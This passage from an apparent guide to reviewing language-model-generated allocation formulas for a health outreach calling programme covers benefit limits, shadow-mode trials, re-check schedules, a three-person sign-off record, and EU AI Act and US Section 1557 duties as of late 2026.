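- **Agreement with planners:** In 60 random pairs that the planner answered the same way twice, no disagreement traces back to the formula.

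The formula that adds 1 point per trait would fail because it takes all 100 calls away from women with neither trait and gives up 10 engaged women. A list with 10 calls for women who are only low-income, 10 for women who are only older and 80 for the rest would pass because it gives up 2.5 engaged women.

The limit on total benefit should apply to the pessimistic end of the estimate. If the estimated loss of 2.5 could be off by 1, the true loss could be 3.5, and the list fails. More simulation runs will narrow the margin of error if it comes from chance in the simulation, but not if it comes from poor estimates of what a call achieves. For small groups, such as the 50 women with both traits, setting the limit in calls is better because the programme can count them exactly.

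Limits can also contradict one another. If the planner had allowed a loss of only 2 engaged women while guaranteeing 10 calls to each single-trait group, no list could have passed, because the guarantees alone would have meant losing 2.5. Checking for such a conflict in a spreadsheet takes a few minutes and should be done before anyone blames the formula.

The agreement limit counts only settled answers because planners are inconsistent on close cases. Suppose 10 of the 60 pairs are close, and the planner gives their usual answer to each 86% of the time. Even a formula that always matched the usual answer would have a 78% chance of at least one disagreement. Asking every pair twice and replacing those where the planner switched cuts the expected number of false disagreements from 1.4 to about 0.3. The reviewer has to replace these pairs before running the formula, or it becomes tempting to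 drop pairs where the formula and the planner disagree.

Some findings should stop deployment whatever the scores are:

- A term in the formula has no source in the planner's record, or a line of the record has no counterpart in the formula or constraints.
- A sign is reversed, or a bonus has no effect.
- A group that the record protects loses calls.
- The code in the live system differs from the code that the reviewer tested.
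- Planners approve deliberately faulty lists about as often as the real one.

A planner may still decide that a limit was too strict. The record should then show both the old and new limits, with the date of the change and the reason for it, and the formula should be tested against the new limit on fresh cases.

### Running the system silently

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the new system produces allocations from live data, but staff keep using the old system and decision-makers don't see the new output. *DEPLOYR*, a paper about connecting models to hospital records, explains that this tests whether the data links work. A silent run can also expose a badly chosen test group, such as one that excluded people based on facts nobody could have known when the prediction was made. A calling programme would make that mistake if it tested its scheduler only on women who stayed until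 the end.

*The silent trial* reports that a silent run revealed problems with a team's model for predicting which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. On past records the model's AUC was 0.90, meaning it ranked a random infant with a blockage above a random infant without one 90% of the time. In the silent run the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and that the images came in a different format. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. The team also learned that patients didn't know how the model would be used in their care, and designed the final interface with that in mind.

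No doctor had acted on the bad predictions. But the prediction model had a right answer for each infant. An objective has no such answer, so a silent run is better at finding broken data than wrong values.

The closest published example of a trial run for an allocation list comes from rental assistance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022, while the existing process continued to decide who got help. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, about the proportion the team had expected. The existing process served few of the people on the list. The run confirmed the forecast of risk but couldn't show whether rental assistance would have helped those people, so the team planned a randomized trial.

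A silent run can check the estimated chance that a woman listens without a call, because many women on the new list won't get one, but it can't check how much a call would have raised that chance. In a restless bandit, each week's silent list is also based on listening that reflects calls made under the old list, so by week ten it may look quite different from the list a live system would have produced.

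The run should last long enough to cover ordinary variation. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions over six months, with results added up month by month. Conditions during the run can differ a lot from those in the test data. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 10.1% of chest X-rays in the silent run came from patients who got worse within four days, compared with 20.3% in the test set. A shift of that size in a calling programme could push a weight across a threshold and move many calls at once.

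### When to repeat the checks

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New prompt or changed priority | Everything, starting with the written priority |
| New language-model version | Nothing while the saved formula stays in use. If the new version writes a formula, everything from the formula review onwards |
| New data or retrained estimates | Automatic tests and allocation comparison. Formula review too, if a column's meaning has changed |
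| Changed budget | Allocation comparison, and planner judgments on any group that loses its calls |
| Other software changes | Automatic tests, and old list against new on the same records |
| A year without any of these | Allocation comparison, and the planner confirms the priority |

The second row applies only if the programme saves the approved formula and runs that copy. If it has the language model generate a formula every week instead, each new formula is untested.

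Halving the budget can remove more than half of the benefit. With 100 calls, the formula that gives 5 points to women with both traits engages 20 extra women. With 50 calls, the same formula engages only 5, a drop of three-quarters, because it no longer reaches any women with neither trait, who gain most.

A model may be retrained too often for a full review each time. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) describes a government system, in use since June 2023, that allocates medicines to districts and retrains its model on new data for every quarterly allocation. On that schedule, a computer can rerun the tests and the comparison each time and alert someone only when a result falls outside a set limit.

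Planners in that programme could also adjust the recommendations, for instance when data arrived late or they wanted a larger safety stock. If a log of these changes shows that planners keep moving supplies towards the same kind of district, the objective probably leaves out something they know.

### The sign-off record

The sign-off record should let someone who joins the programme two years later reconstruct the decision without asking anybody. It holds:

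- the planner's original sentence and the completed form, with dates
- the exact formula, constraints and code in use
- the full prompt, the language model's name and version, and the candidate formulas that nobody chose
- the version of the data and a description of each column
- the limits, with the date the planner set them
- the result of every check, including failures and repairs
- disagreements between planners, and who settled them
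- groups for which the result is unknown
- the events that will reopen the decision, and how to switch back to the old objective

Three people sign the record. The planner with authority takes responsibility for the priority and for who loses under it. A reviewer who wrote neither the prompt nor the formula confirms that the checks took place and that the results are complete. The engineer confirms that the code in use is the code that was tested. In a small charity the engineer may also be the reviewer, but the planner shouldn't be, because the formula should be read by someone new to it. For high-stakes uses, the record should also include a written comment from people who depend on the service, whether or not they agree.

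### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU AI Act applies its main duties to a list of "high-risk" uses, including systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients. *Recital 58* of the Act justifies including these systems on the grounds that they make critical decisions about life and health. Under the draft guidelines summarized in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, software that prioritizes patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment.

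Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028. The law firm notes that the duties, including risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment, have not changed. According to Access Now, a digital-rights group, organizations that use a high-risk system will also have to provide human oversight and monitor how it operates.

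A separate entry, which matters more for outreach, covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. The Commission's draft examples treat a system that prioritizes limited home-care hours as high-risk. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside this entry unless its output affects who gets priority, as a scheduler's output does when it ranks women for 100 calls. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, so a programme should check the current wording before relying on these examples.

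In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes with federal funding. Under section 92.210 of its regulations (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024), covered organizations must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools", whether or not the tools are automated. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The first requirement took effect in July 2024 and the other two in May 2025.

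The rule is still in force. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The US health department's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions.

A second change makes the rule's scope less certain. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for "disparate impact", meaning unequal effects without intent, under its Title VI regulations on race, colour and national origin. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes some of its grounds and enforcement methods from Title VI, so it is harder to predict how the department would treat a formula that disadvantages a racial group without using race. The duty to identify risky tools can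 also miss such a formula, because it depends on a tool's inputs. The American care-management score did not use race, so race would not have triggered that duty.

The invented programme's formula uses age. In its January 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, HHS accepted that age is more likely than race to have a clinical purpose and may need less mitigation. It also suggested auditing tools in real use and testing whether a tool's output changes with the traits it measures, which is similar to the exchange test. The letter predates the current administration, so a programme should confirm that it is still in effect.

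It is unclear whether a call list counts as a patient care tool. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* (2024) explains that section 92.210 leaves out patient scheduling and other administrative tools. But the 2025 letter includes "allocation of resources" among the uses it covers. A list used to decide who gets a nurse's advice is closer to care than one used to decide when to send a reminder.

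| Duty | Applies now? | Would it reach a programme that allocates outreach calls? |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties for emergency triage | From 2 December 2027 | No, unless the calls are part of an emergency service |
| EU high-risk duties for access to public services | From 2 December 2027 | Probably, if a public authority runs the programme and the calls count as an essential service. Not if a charity acts on its own behalf |
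| EU duty to support staff's AI literacy | Yes | Yes, for a programme in the EU whose scheduler meets the Act's definition of AI |
| EU duty to tell people they are talking to an AI | Yes | Only if an AI system speaks to the women itself |
| US ban on discrimination in health programmes (Section 1557) | Yes | Yes, with HHS funding, even if the list is only a scheduling tool |
| US duties on patient care decision tools (section 92.210) | Yes | Uncertain. More likely if the calls deliver care or advice |

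Neither law is likely to apply to a charity such as ARMMAN that calls women in India. The limits and the sign-off record are voluntary commitments for such a charity, and publishing them would let the women and their health workers hold the charity to them.
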